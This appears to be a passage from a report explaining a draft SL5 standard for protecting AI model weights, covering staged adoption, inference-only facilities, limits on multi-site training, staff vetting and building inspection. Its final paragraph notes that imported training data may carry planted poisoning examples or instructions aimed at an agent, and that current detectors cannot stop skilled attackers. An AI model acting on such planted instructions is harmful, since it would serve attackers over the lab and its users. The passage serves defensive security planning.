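Nevo and the SL5 Task Force respond to the complaint that such security slows research by saying they want "optionality", meaning that laboratories would prepare the tools and buildings now and use them only if a model became important enough. Preparation does not slow experiments, but this approach mostly postpones the slowdown, because a company that turned the controls on would face the signing, the approvals and the bandwidth cap all at once. It would probably do so when its research was moving fastest and a delay would hurt most.

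Some cheaper options are available in the meantime. RAND designed its 262 controls for SL3 so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for inference only, using data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facilities could use proven technology, but would have fixed software and limited connections and physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for general use.

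### Training in more than one building

Each weight enclave must fit in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data too large to send under the bandwidth cap must travel on encrypted disks. These rules conflict with training one model across several sites, which companies may want to do when no single site has enough power.

If two sites trained a trillion-parameter model together and exchanged a two-byte correction for every parameter, each exchange would total two terabytes and take 185 days at one megabit per second. A courier who delivered the same data in a day would match a 185-megabit-per-second connection, but would still allow only one exchange a day. Ordinary training methods exchange corrections every few seconds.

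Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make distributed training infeasible. They mention one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning that exchanges corrections once a day by disk. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a leading state, and invite evidence that would let them relax the rule. For now, a laboratory that plans to train across sites can't adopt this part of the standard without changing how it trains.

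### Vetting the people

Two-person approval depends on trustworthy approvers, so the standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and screens them accordingly. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels and their references also sit for interviews. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must enter in pairs.

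Government clearances would be stronger, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for the AI industry. Many of the industry's engineers are also not US citizens, and some of them would be hard to replace. She adds that strict government-style compartments between teams would reduce productivity too much. She also says few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre, so the standard allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the isolated network if they meet the same building rules.

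A private company can't see the records that a government investigator can, and some US states restrict how closely an employer may monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible substitute and leave open whether it is strong enough without government help. The gap is serious because a nation-state attacker that commits a thousand people and several years may find it easier to recruit two employees than to break an encrypted accelerator.

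The standard has a similar weakness in how buildings are inspected. A government official approves the construction of government rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager gives the approval, and the authors ask whether that provides meaningful assurance. Using an outside inspector would be an improvement and would cost little compared with the building.

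An isolated network still needs training data from outside, and that data could contain examples planted to corrupt a model or instructions aimed at an agent. Under AC-4, the company holds the data in a separate staging area until it passes automatic screening, and people review anything the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues state that the best detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker. Meeting the requirement therefore depends on research that may not succeed, and more money may not solve the problem soon.
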